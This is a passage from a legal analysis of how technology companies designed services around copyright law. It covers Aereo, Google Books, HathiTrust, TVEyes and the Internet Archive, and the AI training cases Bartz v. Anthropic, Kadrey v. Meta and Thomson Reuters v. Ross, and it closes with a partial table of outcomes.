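Aereo suspended its service on 28 June 2014. It then tried to fit the law by changing its legal description of the service, without changing the hardware. For two years it had said it only supplied equipment. On 9 July, in a joint letter to Nathan about the next steps in the case, it argued that "[a]fter the Supreme Court's decision, Aereo is a cable system". That status would let it use the statutory licence, and it sent the Copyright Office its accounts and fees.

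The argument had some basis. At the Supreme Court hearing, Justice Sotomayor had asked the broadcasters' lawyer why Aereo was not a cable company, since it seemed to fit the definition. Section 111 covers a "facility" that receives broadcast signals and sends them to paying subscribers by wires, cables, microwave "or other communications channels". Bridy thinks those last words can include the internet. She also argues that Congress adopted the duty to pay and the licence together, as a bargain. The broadcasters wanted Aereo to have the same duty to pay as a cable company, but not at the price the licence gives cable companies.

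The obstacle was an earlier case, *WPIX v. ivi*. The company ivi streamed broadcast stations over the internet to customers across the country and claimed the same licence. In 2012 the Second Circuit, in an opinion by Chin, held that ivi was not a cable system. The court accepted that the definition did not clearly exclude an internet service, but it deferred to the Copyright Office, which had consistently said that internet services did not qualify. The Office worried that programmes would spread beyond their intended local area and that people would then copy them freely.

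ivi was an easy case on those grounds, because it served the whole country and refused to follow the federal rules for cable systems. Bridy describes a much more careful applicant. Capitol Broadcasting Company planned to stream stations only within their own local markets, and in 2007 it described three layers of protection to the Office. It would check each customer's address against a credit card, confirm the customer's location continuously with a small antenna that picked up local FM radio, and encrypt the programmes. The Office agreed that the system was "tightly secured" but still recommended against extending the licence to it, because anyone who broke the security could spread the programmes everywhere. Yet the Office accepted AT&T's U-verse service, which used internet technology on a closed network.

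Aereo had very little chance, because Capitol had lost even though it designed its system to meet the purpose of the restriction. The Copyright Office refused to process Aereo's filing on 16 July, citing *ivi*. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons reports that the Office also rejected Aereo's argument that the Supreme Court had in effect overturned *ivi*.

Nathan agreed with the Office on 23 October. She held that Aereo's similarity to a cable system did not make it one, and described the company as "[d]oing its best to turn lemons into lemonade". Her order barred Aereo from sending out programmes "while the programs are still being broadcast" (quoted in Mann, 2014, *Aereo hit by nationwide injunction*). In November, Aereo filed for bankruptcy, and its assets went up for auction.

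FilmOn, which was connected to the BarryDriller service in California, took the argument further. In 2015 Judge George Wu in Los Angeles ruled that FilmOn could qualify for the licence, relying on the wording of section 111. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., decided the opposite later that year. The Ninth Circuit reversed Wu in *Fox Television Stations v. Aereokiller* (2017), finding the statute unclear about internet services and deferring to the Copyright Office, as the Second Circuit had in *ivi*. No appeals court has accepted that a service like Aereo's can use the cable licence.

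### Whether Aereo was punished for complying

Aereo's supporters could say that it had followed the law. It read a binding decision, built what that decision seemed to permit, and won in two courts. Nathan took this reliance seriously, writing that Aereo had invested heavily on the assumption that the Second Circuit "meant what it said" in Cablevision. If a company can follow an appeals court's reasoning so closely and still lose its business, other companies have less reason to read such decisions carefully.

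The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, told the Supreme Court that a victory for Aereo would benefit only "Risk-Taking Lawyers" and the creators of inefficient technologies. This description is partisan, but there is good evidence that Aereo knew it was taking a risk. Walker had warned that making separate copies would not generally free a company from copyright liability. In 2009 the government had told the Supreme Court that parts of his opinion could support overly broad and incorrect claims about the Act. Aereo also avoided New Jersey's channels, which it would have had less reason to do if it had expected other courts to agree with the Second Circuit.

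Aereo also relied on a ruling about another company's product. When Aereo launched, the Second Circuit had never approved a live television service that operated without a licence, so the company was predicting how judges would extend the ruling, and the Supreme Court could still overrule it.

The complaint has more force against what happened after June 2014. The Supreme Court held that Aereo had to follow the same rule as cable companies, and Aereo then offered to pay as they did. It was told that it had to negotiate with each copyright owner instead, and any of them could refuse. The Copyright Office had taken that position long before Aereo existed, and the *ivi* decision came out in Aereo's first year, so the company had fair warning here too. But that does not explain why a service similar enough to cable to need permission should be too different to get it on the same terms. Bridy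 attributes this to Congress, which wrote the copyright owners' right to cover any technology but the licence to cover only particular ones. Congress had updated the licensing rules for satellite companies in 1988 and for microwave systems in 1994, but not for the internet.

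## Google Books: search with deliberately limited excerpts

Google scanned more than 20 million library books for Google Books, at least four million of them under copyright and copied without permission. Because Google made the copies itself, it could not argue, as Cablevision and Aereo had, that its customers made them, so it relied on fair use. In October 2015 the Second Circuit ruled for Google, largely because the public could see only short, scattered excerpts of each book. The court later compared two other services, a television search company and an online library, with Google Books and ruled against both.

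### From the library shelf to the search page

Google began the project in 2004 through agreements with research libraries, including those of Harvard, Oxford and the University of Michigan. Judge Pierre Leval described the system in his opinion for the Second Circuit in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015). The libraries chose the books. Google scanned each one, extracted machine-readable text and indexed it. It kept the page images so that it could extract the text again as its software improved. Each library could download digital copies of the books it had supplied. Most of the books were non-fiction and out of print.

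Anyone could search the index for free. The results listed every book that contained the search term and how many times the term appeared in each, and sometimes gave links for buying or borrowing the book. Google showed no advertising to people using the search and earned nothing when they bought a book through a link.

A count alone can mislead. Leval imagined a reader interested in Einstein's theories who finds a book that mentions "Einstein" 39 times, but only because the author's cat has that name. Google therefore also showed short extracts, called snippets, and limited them in several ways:

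- **Size:** Google divided an ordinary page into eight horizontal strips, each of which was one snippet. On a page of 24 lines, a snippet was three lines long. The strips ignored where sentences began and ended.
- **Number:** A search for one term showed at most three snippets from a book, and no more than one from any page. Repeating the search, even from another computer, produced the same three.
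- **Blocked text:** Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one whole page in every ten, or about 22% of the book.
- **Excluded books:** Google showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, because a single snippet might give readers everything they wanted.
- **Removal:** From 2005, copyright owners could fill in an online form to remove a book from snippet view.

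Google kept the scans on computers the public could not reach through the internet, and protected them with the same security systems it used for its own confidential information.

A searcher could see more of a book by trying different terms. The authors' lawyers employed researchers to find out how much more, and they spent weeks running searches on the plaintiffs' books. The researchers never recovered as much as 16% of a book, and the text they recovered was mostly in scattered pieces. This is good evidence that the limits worked, since the researchers were trying to show the opposite. In a 300-page book, 16% would be 384 snippets. At three snippets a search, that would take at least 128 search terms, and more if any of the results overlapped.

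These limits did not satisfy the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation that had joined the suit. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2015), it told the Supreme Court that Google had made "nearly the entire book available for display", since a searcher could in theory reach any of the 78% that Google had not blocked. Leval had found that the other limits prevented this in practice, and that the order of the text mattered as much as the quantity. A list of every word in a book, arranged alphabetically, would be of little use to a reader. But he warned that a continuous passage amounting to 16% of a book would raise "a very different question", so 16% is not a safe limit for another company to copy.

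### Where the limits mattered in the ruling

The authors sued in September 2005. The two sides later agreed to a settlement under which Google would have paid copyright owners and sold online access to the scanned books. In March 2011 Judge Chin rejected it as unfair to authors who relied on the named plaintiffs to represent them. The case continued over the more limited service, and in November 2013 Chin ruled that this service was fair use.

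Chin had ruled against Cablevision in 2007 and had dissented in Aereo's case seven months earlier, so he was not a judge who favoured technology companies. The Second Circuit upheld his decision, and Leval's opinion shows how much each of the four fair use factors depended on Google's design.

To assess the purpose of Google's use, Leval asked whether it was "transformative", meaning that it added something new with a further purpose. He had proposed this idea in a 1990 law review article, and the Supreme Court adopted it in 1994 in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a case about a rap parody. Leval found the search index highly transformative because it gave people information about books that they could not otherwise have obtained, and snippets made that information more useful. Google hoped to profit indirectly by strengthening its position in internet search, but Leval did not think this outweighed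 the new purpose. The limits on snippets did not matter much to this part of his reasoning, although he said that snippets would lose their advantage if they showed enough text to compete with the book.

The nature of the copied works made no difference. The plaintiffs' books were factual, but Leval said he would have reached the same view if they had been novels.

Google had copied every book in full, which looked like the weakest point in its case. Leval reasoned that a search engine cannot reliably show whether a word appears in a book unless it has the whole text. He then considered how much text the public could see, rather than how much Google had copied. Without the snippet limits, Google would have had no good answer on this factor.

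The limits also determined the effect on the market. Leval accepted that authors would lose some sales to Google Books. A student who needed to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio could find the year, 1921, in a snippet from a biography and never look at the book. But copyright protects an author's way of expressing facts, not the facts themselves. Readers who wanted the author's writing would rarely find enough of it in snippets, and buying the book would usually cost less than the labour of collecting them.

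The authors also feared that hackers would steal the scans and put them online. Leval agreed that unreasonable exposure to such a theft could defeat a fair use defence. But the authors had not identified any theft, and their own security expert had praised Google's systems.

Google's limits therefore reduced the harm that matters most in copyright law, which is people using the copy as a substitute for the original. Authors were much better off with Google showing three lines at a time instead of whole chapters, while Aereo's use of thousands of small antennas instead of one large one did not help broadcasters. Google Books also gave its users something different from a book, so it was not a design-around in the usual sense.

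The authors also argued that Google had taken over a market for licences. Publishers already allowed Amazon's "Search Inside the Book", for example, to show substantial portions of their books. Leval replied that such programmes let people read much more of the text than Google's excerpts did, and that copyright gives authors no exclusive right to supply information about their books. He added that the authors' claim "would be strong" if Google had put the full scans online.

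#### Objections to the ruling

Leval repeatedly limited his conclusions to the service as Google ran it at the time, so Google could not safely assume that the ruling would still protect it if it relaxed its limits. The authors saw this as a weakness in the decision, and complained in their petition that the court had concentrated on the text "Google is currently choosing to display". They argued that a use should count as transformative only if it produces new expression, as a parody does, and that the court had let a useful purpose override the rest of the fair use test.

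They also objected that Google could analyse the complete text internally to improve its search business, which the snippet limits did not prevent. Leval ruled on the scanning, the search function, the snippets and the libraries' copies, but did not rule separately on other internal uses.

The American Society of Journalists and Authors (ASJA, 2016) supported the petition to the Supreme Court with a brief in which it attacked "inventing around copyright" and cited the Napster and Aereo decisions. The comparison with those cases is weak for the snippets, which gave authors real protection, but more reasonable for the copying that the public never saw. The Court declined to hear the case in April 2016.

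### A design older than the ruling

Google started the project eleven years before Leval's decision, so it did not design the snippets in response to that ruling. The court approved an existing design, as the Supreme Court had done with the Betamax. But Google very probably drew on earlier search-engine law when it designed the snippets.

In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that a search engine made fair use of photographs when it copied them from the web and displayed them as thumbnails, partly because the thumbnails had too little detail to replace the originals. The court took the same view of Google's own image search in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007), when the Google Books litigation was already under way. A Google Books snippet similarly shows enough text to identify a book but too little to replace it.

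Leval cited both decisions but did not say whether Google had planned its snippets with *Kelly* in mind. That link is an inference from the dates and the resemblance, though it would be surprising if a search company's lawyers had ignored the leading case on search engines a year after the court decided it.

### HathiTrust and search without excerpts

Leval had a closer precedent from his own court in the HathiTrust case. In 2008 a group of universities that had worked with Google created HathiTrust to manage a shared collection of the scans. HathiTrust had about eighty member institutions and held more than ten million works, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust*. The public could search the collection, but the results gave only page numbers and the number of matches on each page. In *2nd Circuit Issues Its Fair Use Ruling in Authors Guild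 v. HathiTrust*, McNamara, Steinman and Schary (2014) compare these results to a library's card catalogue.

The Authors Guild and other plaintiffs sued HathiTrust, and the Second Circuit held in June 2014 that its search function was fair use. HathiTrust had an easier case than Google because it was non-profit and showed no text to people who searched. Sixteen months later, in the Google case, Leval had to explain why a profit-making company could show excerpts.

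HathiTrust also provided complete books to people whose disabilities prevented them from reading print. The Association of Research Libraries (2014) reported that the court approved this too. A service therefore does not always have to restrict itself to excerpts. Publishers produced few books in formats these readers could use, so HathiTrust's copies replaced very few sales. The association also reported that the court sent a question about preservation copies back to the trial court to determine whether the plaintiffs were entitled to raise it.

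### TVEyes and the ten-minute clip

TVEyes did for television roughly what Google had done for books. It recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and made a searchable database from the closed captions. Clients, including journalists, companies and government bodies, paid about $500 a month. When a client clicked on a search result, TVEyes played a video that began 14 seconds before the search term and ran for up to ten minutes. Clients could also save, download and e-mail clips.

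Fox News sued TVEyes over 19 Fox broadcasts. The trial judge decided that searching for clips and watching them was fair use, but that some other features, such as unrestricted e-mailing, were not. Fox did not challenge the search function on appeal, so the Second Circuit's decision in *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc.* (2018) was mainly about whether clients could watch the results.

Judge Dennis Jacobs ruled for Fox. He found the clips "somewhat transformative" because they saved clients from watching weeks of programmes to find the few minutes they needed. That finding helped TVEyes only slightly, because it was selling Fox's material unchanged to people who, like Fox's viewers, wanted to learn the news.

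The length of the clips was a much bigger problem. TVEyes had set a limit, as Google had, but news reports on a single subject are usually short, so a ten-minute clip would probably include everything a client wanted from Fox. Jacobs called the service "radically dissimilar" to Google Books on this point. Google had set its limits according to what readers might want from a book, which is why it showed nothing from cookbooks.

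During the lawsuit, TVEyes added a feature meant to stop clients from playing consecutive clips to watch an entire programme. Fox and TVEyes disagreed about whether it worked. Even if it had worked perfectly, it would not have helped much, because most clients needed only one clip.

Jacobs also found that TVEyes had harmed Fox's market. He reasoned that searchable clips were worth millions of dollars, because TVEyes's clients were willing to pay that much for them, and that Fox could have sold such a service itself or licensed someone else to do so. This argument is a little circular, because any successful unlicensed service shows that somebody will pay for it. But it is stronger against TVEyes than it would have been against Google, because TVEyes's clients were paying to see Fox's footage.

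TVEyes also argued, based on the Cablevision ruling, that it was not directly responsible for the copying. Jacobs easily rejected this because Cablevision had stored only the programmes its subscribers asked for, while TVEyes decided what to record and kept it for 32 days.

Judge Lewis Kaplan agreed with the result but doubted that the clips were transformative at all. He said the search function found the material, and the clips then delivered it unchanged. He also thought the court should avoid unnecessary pronouncements about technology that was changing so quickly. Some internet television services already let subscribers record programmes and replay them later, so TVEyes's clips offered less added convenience than before. The ruling allowed TVEyes to keep selling its search function, but without Fox's video.

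### The Internet Archive and one loan for each copy

The Internet Archive, a non-profit organisation, limited the number of readers instead of the length of the excerpt. In 2011 it began scanning printed books and lending the scans for free. It lent only as many scans of a book at one time as it had printed copies in storage, and called this controlled digital lending. Borrowers could take out ten books for up to 14 days each, and software was supposed to lock downloaded copies when the loan ended. A library may lend a printed book without permission, and the Archive argued that lending a scan to one person at a time was much the same.

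The Archive later relaxed the limit. In 2018 it began to count partner libraries' printed copies, adding one possible loan for each library that had the book in its non-circulating collection. In March 2020, after the pandemic had closed schools and libraries, it allowed up to 10,000 people to borrow the same book at once. Four large publishers sued on 1 June over 127 books, all also sold as e-books. The Archive restored its usual limits later that month.

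By then the Archive offered more than 3.2 million copyrighted books, and its users borrowed about 70,000 a day.

The publishers had their strongest case against the emergency programme, but they also won against the ordinary lending. In *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024), Judge Beth Robinson of the Second Circuit found that the Archive's copies had the same purpose as the publishers' books, because people borrowed them to read. An e-book made from a printed book is a standard example of a derivative work, a new version that the copyright owner has the right to control. Although the Archive limited the number of loans, each borrower still received the entire book.

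Robinson drew on an earlier case about ReDigi, a company that let people resell digital music files. In that case, the Second Circuit had said it could not disregard the Copyright Act just because a company tried to offset the effects of its copying by destroying another copy. The Archive's limit was a similar attempt to keep the number of usable copies the same. In Robinson's view, that did not make the copying fair use, and Congress had given libraries only narrow permission to make copies.

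The limit also made the Archive's service look more like something the publishers already sold. The publishers licensed e-books to libraries for one borrower per copy at a time. Some of those licences expired after two years or 26 loans, so libraries had to keep buying them. The Archive advertised its scans to libraries with the line "You Don't Have to Buy it Again!" Like the e-mails in *Grokster*, that slogan gave the judges an unusually clear statement of what the service was for.

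The Archive did offer evidence that it had not reduced sales. Its expert, Rasmus Jørgensen, studied demand for the 127 books on OverDrive, a service that many libraries use to lend e-books. He reasoned that if readers had been using the Archive as a substitute, OverDrive loans should have increased when the emergency programme closed, but they fell. He also found no increase in sales of Hachette's printed books and e-books.

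The comparison was worth making, but it was limited. The Archive returned to its normal lending in June 2020 rather than stopping altogether, so the comparison could show only the effect of the extra loans. Demand for e-books may also have fallen for other reasons as lockdowns eased. The Archive had to prove that it did no harm, and the court also had to consider what would happen if many other organisations did the same. In the closing lines of the opinion, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *Appellate Court Affirms District Court Ruling in Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), Robinson warned of widespread copying that would leave authors unpaid and with less reason to write.

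She did reject the publishers' claim that the lending was commercial. The Archive charged nothing, and its requests for donations and small income from links to a bookshop were too loosely connected to the lending to make it commercial. What readers could get from each service mattered more than whether its operator was a business. Google had won despite its commercial motives, and the Archive lost even though it made no direct profit from the books.

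The Archive did not ask the full Second Circuit or the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Hachette Book Group, et al., v. Internet Archive*. The trial court had limited its judgment to printed books that are also available for electronic licensing, so the courts did not decide whether the Archive may lend scans of books that nobody offers in electronic form.

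## AI companies' book collections: buying and scanning to fit fair use

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Before that, it had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the scans of purchased books were fair use and that the pirated library was not. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Both collections gave its engineers much the same kind of text, so the outcome depended heavily on how the company had acquired each copy.

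### From pirate libraries to printed books

Anthropic's Claude is a large language model, a program that learns to write by processing enormous amounts of text. Anthropic decided that books were the most cost-effective way to make such a model write well. In *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how the company obtained them.

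In early 2021 Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he took at least five million copies from Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic could have bought books from the start, but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog".

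Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", though it kept its copies. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and asked him to get "all the books in the world" with as little legal and business work as possible. Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of printed books in bulk from distributors and retailers, often second-hand. Contractors stripped the bindings, cut the pages to size, scanned them and discarded the paper.

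Anthropic began buying the books in spring 2024, and Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued it that August. No court had yet decided whether training a model like Claude on books was fair use, so Anthropic had no ruling on AI to design around. But it did have the Google Books decision, a manager who knew that project well, and its own legal worries, so the law very probably shaped the plan. The fact that Anthropic destroyed the books is weaker evidence of this, because loose pages are also quicker to scan than bound ones. Google had borrowed its books from libraries and had to return them.

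### Three uses of the same books

Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for a single purpose, training. Alsup disagreed and applied the four fair use factors separately to three sets of copies.

| Factor | Copies made for training | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For Anthropic | For Anthropic | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
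| Amount taken | For Anthropic | For Anthropic | Against |
| Effect on the market | For Anthropic | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

For training, engineers copied selected books from the library, removed page numbers and other clutter, converted the words into numbers, and copied those numbers repeatedly while the model learned. Alsup called this use "exceedingly transformative" and compared the model to a reader who learns from books and then writes something different. The authors predicted that it would lead to many competing works, but he said this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same. He accepted that a market in training licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it.

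He approved the purchased scans for a narrower reason. Anthropic owned each printed book and was entitled to keep it, and the scan replaced it with a searchable version that took up less space. The number of copies did not increase, and Anthropic did not share the files outside the company. The Second Circuit had rejected similar arguments about the number of copies from ReDigi and the Internet Archive, but both had distributed digital copies to other people.

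Every fair use factor weighed against the pirated library. Each download replaced a copy Anthropic could have bought, and the company planned to keep the files "forever", including books it had decided not to train on. Buying the same title later did not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages. Alsup also doubted that a company could justify pirating a book even if it trained on the book immediately and then deleted it, but he did not need to decide that.

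Under this reasoning two companies could train identical models on identical text, and only the one that had pirated its library would owe damages.

### The settlement

Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated copies. The eventual list of eligible books had 482,460 titles, so statutory damages could have ranged from about $362 million, at $750 a work, to $72 billion, at the maximum for wilful infringement. In August 2025 the two sides agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work before costs.

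Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the agreement on 20 July 2026 in the same court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Its main terms are these:

- **Books covered:** The settlement covers only listed books from LibGen and PiLiMi that had a standard book number and a timely copyright registration. Owners of other books keep their claims.
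- **Claims given up:** Owners of listed books cannot sue over Anthropic's past copying of them as input for its models. They can still sue over what the models produce, and over any conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards.
- **Pirated files:** Anthropic must destroy them. It also stated that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that it trained some models on parts of both collections, so the statement can be true only if it never sold those models.

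Some objectors wanted Anthropic to delete its models or stop training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín replied that these requests went beyond the settlement, so Anthropic can keep the library it bought.

By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works. Martínez-Olguín awarded the lawyers about $101.5 million of the $187.5 million they had requested, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Three appeals followed in August, two from law firms left out of the fee award and one from a class member who objected to the terms. About 100 authors and publishers who had opted out are suing separately.

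In November, the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the week of 23 November as the expected date for the first payments, about 70% of each award. That is about $2,203.56 a work, according to the authors' lawyers, as cited in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026). The remaining $450 million was originally due by September 2027. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reported that Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 brought the deadline forward to within 30 days.

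The settlement also means an appeals court is unlikely to review Alsup's fair use ruling. Other judges may find it persuasive, but a trial judge's decision does not bind them.

### Kadrey v. Meta and the flooded market

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled on similar facts in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta had first tried to license books from publishers, then downloaded them from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Thirteen authors sued. Chhabria also found that the training was fair use, but said that better-prepared authors might win.

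Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison with students because a person using a model can produce far more competing work than any student could, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes. He thought a model might therefore harm authors by diluting the market, even if nothing it wrote copied a particular book. Famous writers might be safe, but the volume of new work could prevent "the next Agatha Christie" from finding readers (quoted in Publishers Weekly). Meta won because the plaintiffs had not mentioned this theory in their complaint and offered "no meaningful evidence" for it (quoted by the lawyer Barry Sookman, 2025).

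Dilution is an unusual kind of market harm because the competing works are not copies of the original book. It would also be hard to prove that training on one author's book reduced that author's sales, since Meta's model learned from so many others. But Chhabria's theory is much harder to design around than Alsup's distinction between bought and pirated copies, because a company can change where it gets its books without changing what its model can write.

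The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they were made for, so the pirated source did not by itself defeat Meta's fair use defence.

#### The upload settings

Chhabria left open a separate claim about how Meta had downloaded the books. Meta used BitTorrent, which normally sends pieces of a file to other users during the download and then keeps offering them the complete file, a practice called seeding. The authors cited a Meta manager's testimony that the company had changed its settings to minimize seeding. They argued that Meta had still uploaded pieces during the downloads, and that the change showed it knew the risk. Meta said it had taken precautions against seeding and that there was no evidence it had passed on the authors' books.

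Downloading a book involves the reproduction right, and Meta had a fair use defence for that based on training. Uploading involves the distribution right, as it did for Napster's users, and giving pirated books to strangers does not train a model. A setting that limited uploads therefore reduced Meta's legal risk. It would also have helped authors somewhat, since fewer pirated copies would have reached other people. How much it helped depends on whether it limited uploads during the downloads as well as after them, which was disputed.

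### Output filters

Language models can memorise parts of the text they learn from. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models could recite books almost word for word, and he quoted an internal message that they had memorised "A LOT, like A LOT". Anthropic put separate software between the model and Claude's users to stop infringing text from reaching them.

Alsup compared this software to Google's limits on snippets. In weighing the amount taken, he considered how much text reached the public, as Leval had, and apparently none did. On market harm, he relied on the authors' concession that Claude had not given users copies or close imitations of their books. He said several times that infringing replies would have made it a different case.

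There was less evidence about Anthropic's filter than about Google's snippets, which the plaintiffs' researchers had tested for weeks. In *Bartz* the authors did not claim that the filter let their text through, so Alsup did not have to decide how well it worked.

After Llama's main training, Meta trained it further so that it would not repeat certain text, according to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025). Building this protection into the model suits Meta because people can download its models and run them without any filter on Meta's servers. Chhabria noted that even prompts designed to extract the plaintiffs' books produced no more than about 50 words from any of them.

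The U.S. Copyright Office took a similar view of filters in a May 2025 report, writing that where they work, the amount taken "will weigh less heavily against fair use". *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on how further training can make models recite copyrighted books, points out that if people find new ways to extract text, a filter that once supported a fair use defence may stop being good enough, and the developer may have to keep improving it. Napster faced a similar demand to improve its filter. The paper also warns that some countries may treat a model containing copies as infringing wherever the developer distributes it, so American fair use would not help there.

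No filter could have rescued Anthropic's pirated library, because that claim concerned how the company got the books and not what Claude wrote.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026, an AI company lost in the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

Ross Intelligence sold a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions, which are not copyrighted. Its rival Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters, sells access to the same opinions with headnotes, which are its editors' short summaries of legal points. To train its system, Ross hired LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, and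 the trial judge found that they had copied 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable jury could disagree.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) upheld that decision. She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that the use was not fair because Ross used them for "a highly similar purpose" to compete directly with Westlaw. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The criticism has some merit, since Westlaw's editors generally follow the wording of the opinions they summarise.

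Ross's search engine showed customers only text from opinions, never headnotes, but that was not enough to save a product that had learned from a competitor's material. The same court had ruled the other way in April in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, a case about a website that published technical standards word for word. The standards had become part of building codes, and the court thought UpCodes had probably made fair use of them because it was telling people what the law was. The owner of the standards had also failed to prove that the site was taking its market, as the law firm Sterne Kessler explains. AI companies had hoped to use that decision, though Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, warned that it might not apply easily to them. The two results seem to depend more on purpose and competition than on how much copied text users could see, since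 UpCodes showed all of it and Ross none.

*Ross* does not overturn the California rulings. The Third Circuit covers mainly Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, and Alsup had already distinguished the trial decision because Ross's system did not write anything new and Ross was building a rival to Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". But an appeals court has now ruled against a developer over AI training, and a company that trains a specialised product on a competitor's work has a clear reason to worry. The ruling leaves open whether a general model that can write a novel competes with the novels it learned from.

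### Dividing development into stages

Ross did not dispute that it was responsible for LegalEase's copying, so the court had no reason to consider whether using a contractor could have protected Ross. Yew and Hadfield-Menell (2023) argue in *Break It Till You Make It* that splitting the work between two companies could leave neither clearly liable.

Developers usually build a model in two stages. They pre-train it on a very large, general collection of data, then fine-tune it for a particular task with a much smaller one. Yew and Hadfield-Menell imagine a system that completes melodies and produces a hit very similar to Ariana Grande's "Thank U, Next". If one company did everything, a court could plausibly find that it had copied her music. They then divide the same work in two:

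1. Company A pre-trains a model on recordings that include Grande's. The model turns songs into lists of numbers and does not write music, so A can say that it only analysed them.
2. Company B adds a part that writes melodies and trains it on music in the public domain. B can say that it never used Grande's songs, and perhaps that none of its staff had heard them.

The finished system and the song are the same as before. Scholars had proposed legal tests that judged training by what the model eventually produced, but here the company that used the protected music produced nothing people could hear. Yew and Hadfield-Menell compare this to file-sharing, where companies also divided a system so that responsibility was hard to assign. They add that a developer could hold less incriminating information by leaving data collection to an outside firm. Such information mattered in *Bartz*, where Anthropic's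 own emails damaged it considerably.

Alsup's approach answers part of this argument. He judged each set of copies separately and cited Ninth Circuit decisions holding that intermediate copies can infringe even if the final product does not. Company A would still have to justify copying Grande's recordings, and it could not do so if it had pirated them for a permanent library. Company B would be at some risk too, because a court might decide that it had copied the song through A's model, even if unknowingly.

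Secondary liability is less useful than it was in 2023. After *Cox*, Grande could not hold A liable merely because A knew what B's system was producing. Yew and Hadfield-Menell propose that developers of general models owe authors a duty of care, which would require developers to monitor training and test how other companies use the resulting models. They suggest that judges could build this duty into either fair use or secondary liability. *Cox* makes it difficult to do so through secondary liability, so fair use now looks more promising unless Congress acts.

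No court has ruled on an arrangement like theirs, and neither Anthropic's use of scanning contractors nor Ross's use of LegalEase shows that a company divided its work to escape liability. If a company did, only the legal description of the work would change, and Grande would still face the same competing song, with fewer people to sue.

### What the changes did for authors

Anthropic's switch from pirating books to buying them helped authors less than the legal result suggests. Many of the copies it bought were second-hand, and authors normally earn a royalty only when a book is sold new. Alsup assumed that scanning had also cost authors some sales of digital editions, but held that copyright did not protect them from that loss. Destroying each used copy after scanning took it off the market, but this could have helped sales of new copies only slightly.

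Authors received the usual royalty on new books. One can reasonably call that compliance, because copyright law lets a buyer read a book many times without paying again. The authors objected that a company training a commercial product should pay for that use as well.

A second-hand book usually costs a tiny fraction of the $3,000 a work that Anthropic agreed to pay for piracy. Other developers therefore have a strong reason to buy books rather than pirate them, but under Alsup's ruling they have little reason to ask for a licence.

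Output filters help authors more when they work, because they stop readers from getting the book itself from the model, but they don't prevent the new, competing books that worried Chhabria. A licence would at least pay authors for that risk, and Alsup thought Turvey might have got some licences if he had kept talking to publishers. Another large technology company signed such an agreement with a major publisher soon afterwards.

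## Which designs survived in court, and why

Courts accepted four of the ten designs in this table and rejected six. The last column shows how long each design, or the legal reading behind it, lasted.

| Design and year of the ruling | Wording at issue | Technical feature | Before or after the ruling | Outcome | Time it bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betamax (1984) | Secondary liability for selling copying equipment | A home recorder with lawful uses | Before | Accepted | No end date |
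| Napster (2001) | Knowledge and control of infringement | Songs on users' computers, index on Napster's | Before | Rejected | About 2 years, from 1999 |
| Aimster (2003) | Knowledge of infringement | Encryption that hid users' activity | Before the Napster appeal ruling | Rejected | Under 3 years, from August 2000 |
| Grokster and StreamCast (2005) | Knowledge and control of infringement | No index on the companies' servers | Partly after Napster | Rejected | 4 years 4 months, from the Napster ruling |
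| Cablevision (2008) | "Copy" and performance "to the public" | Short buffers, one recording per subscriber | Before | Accepted | No end date for the recorder; 5 years 10 months for the reasoning about audiences |
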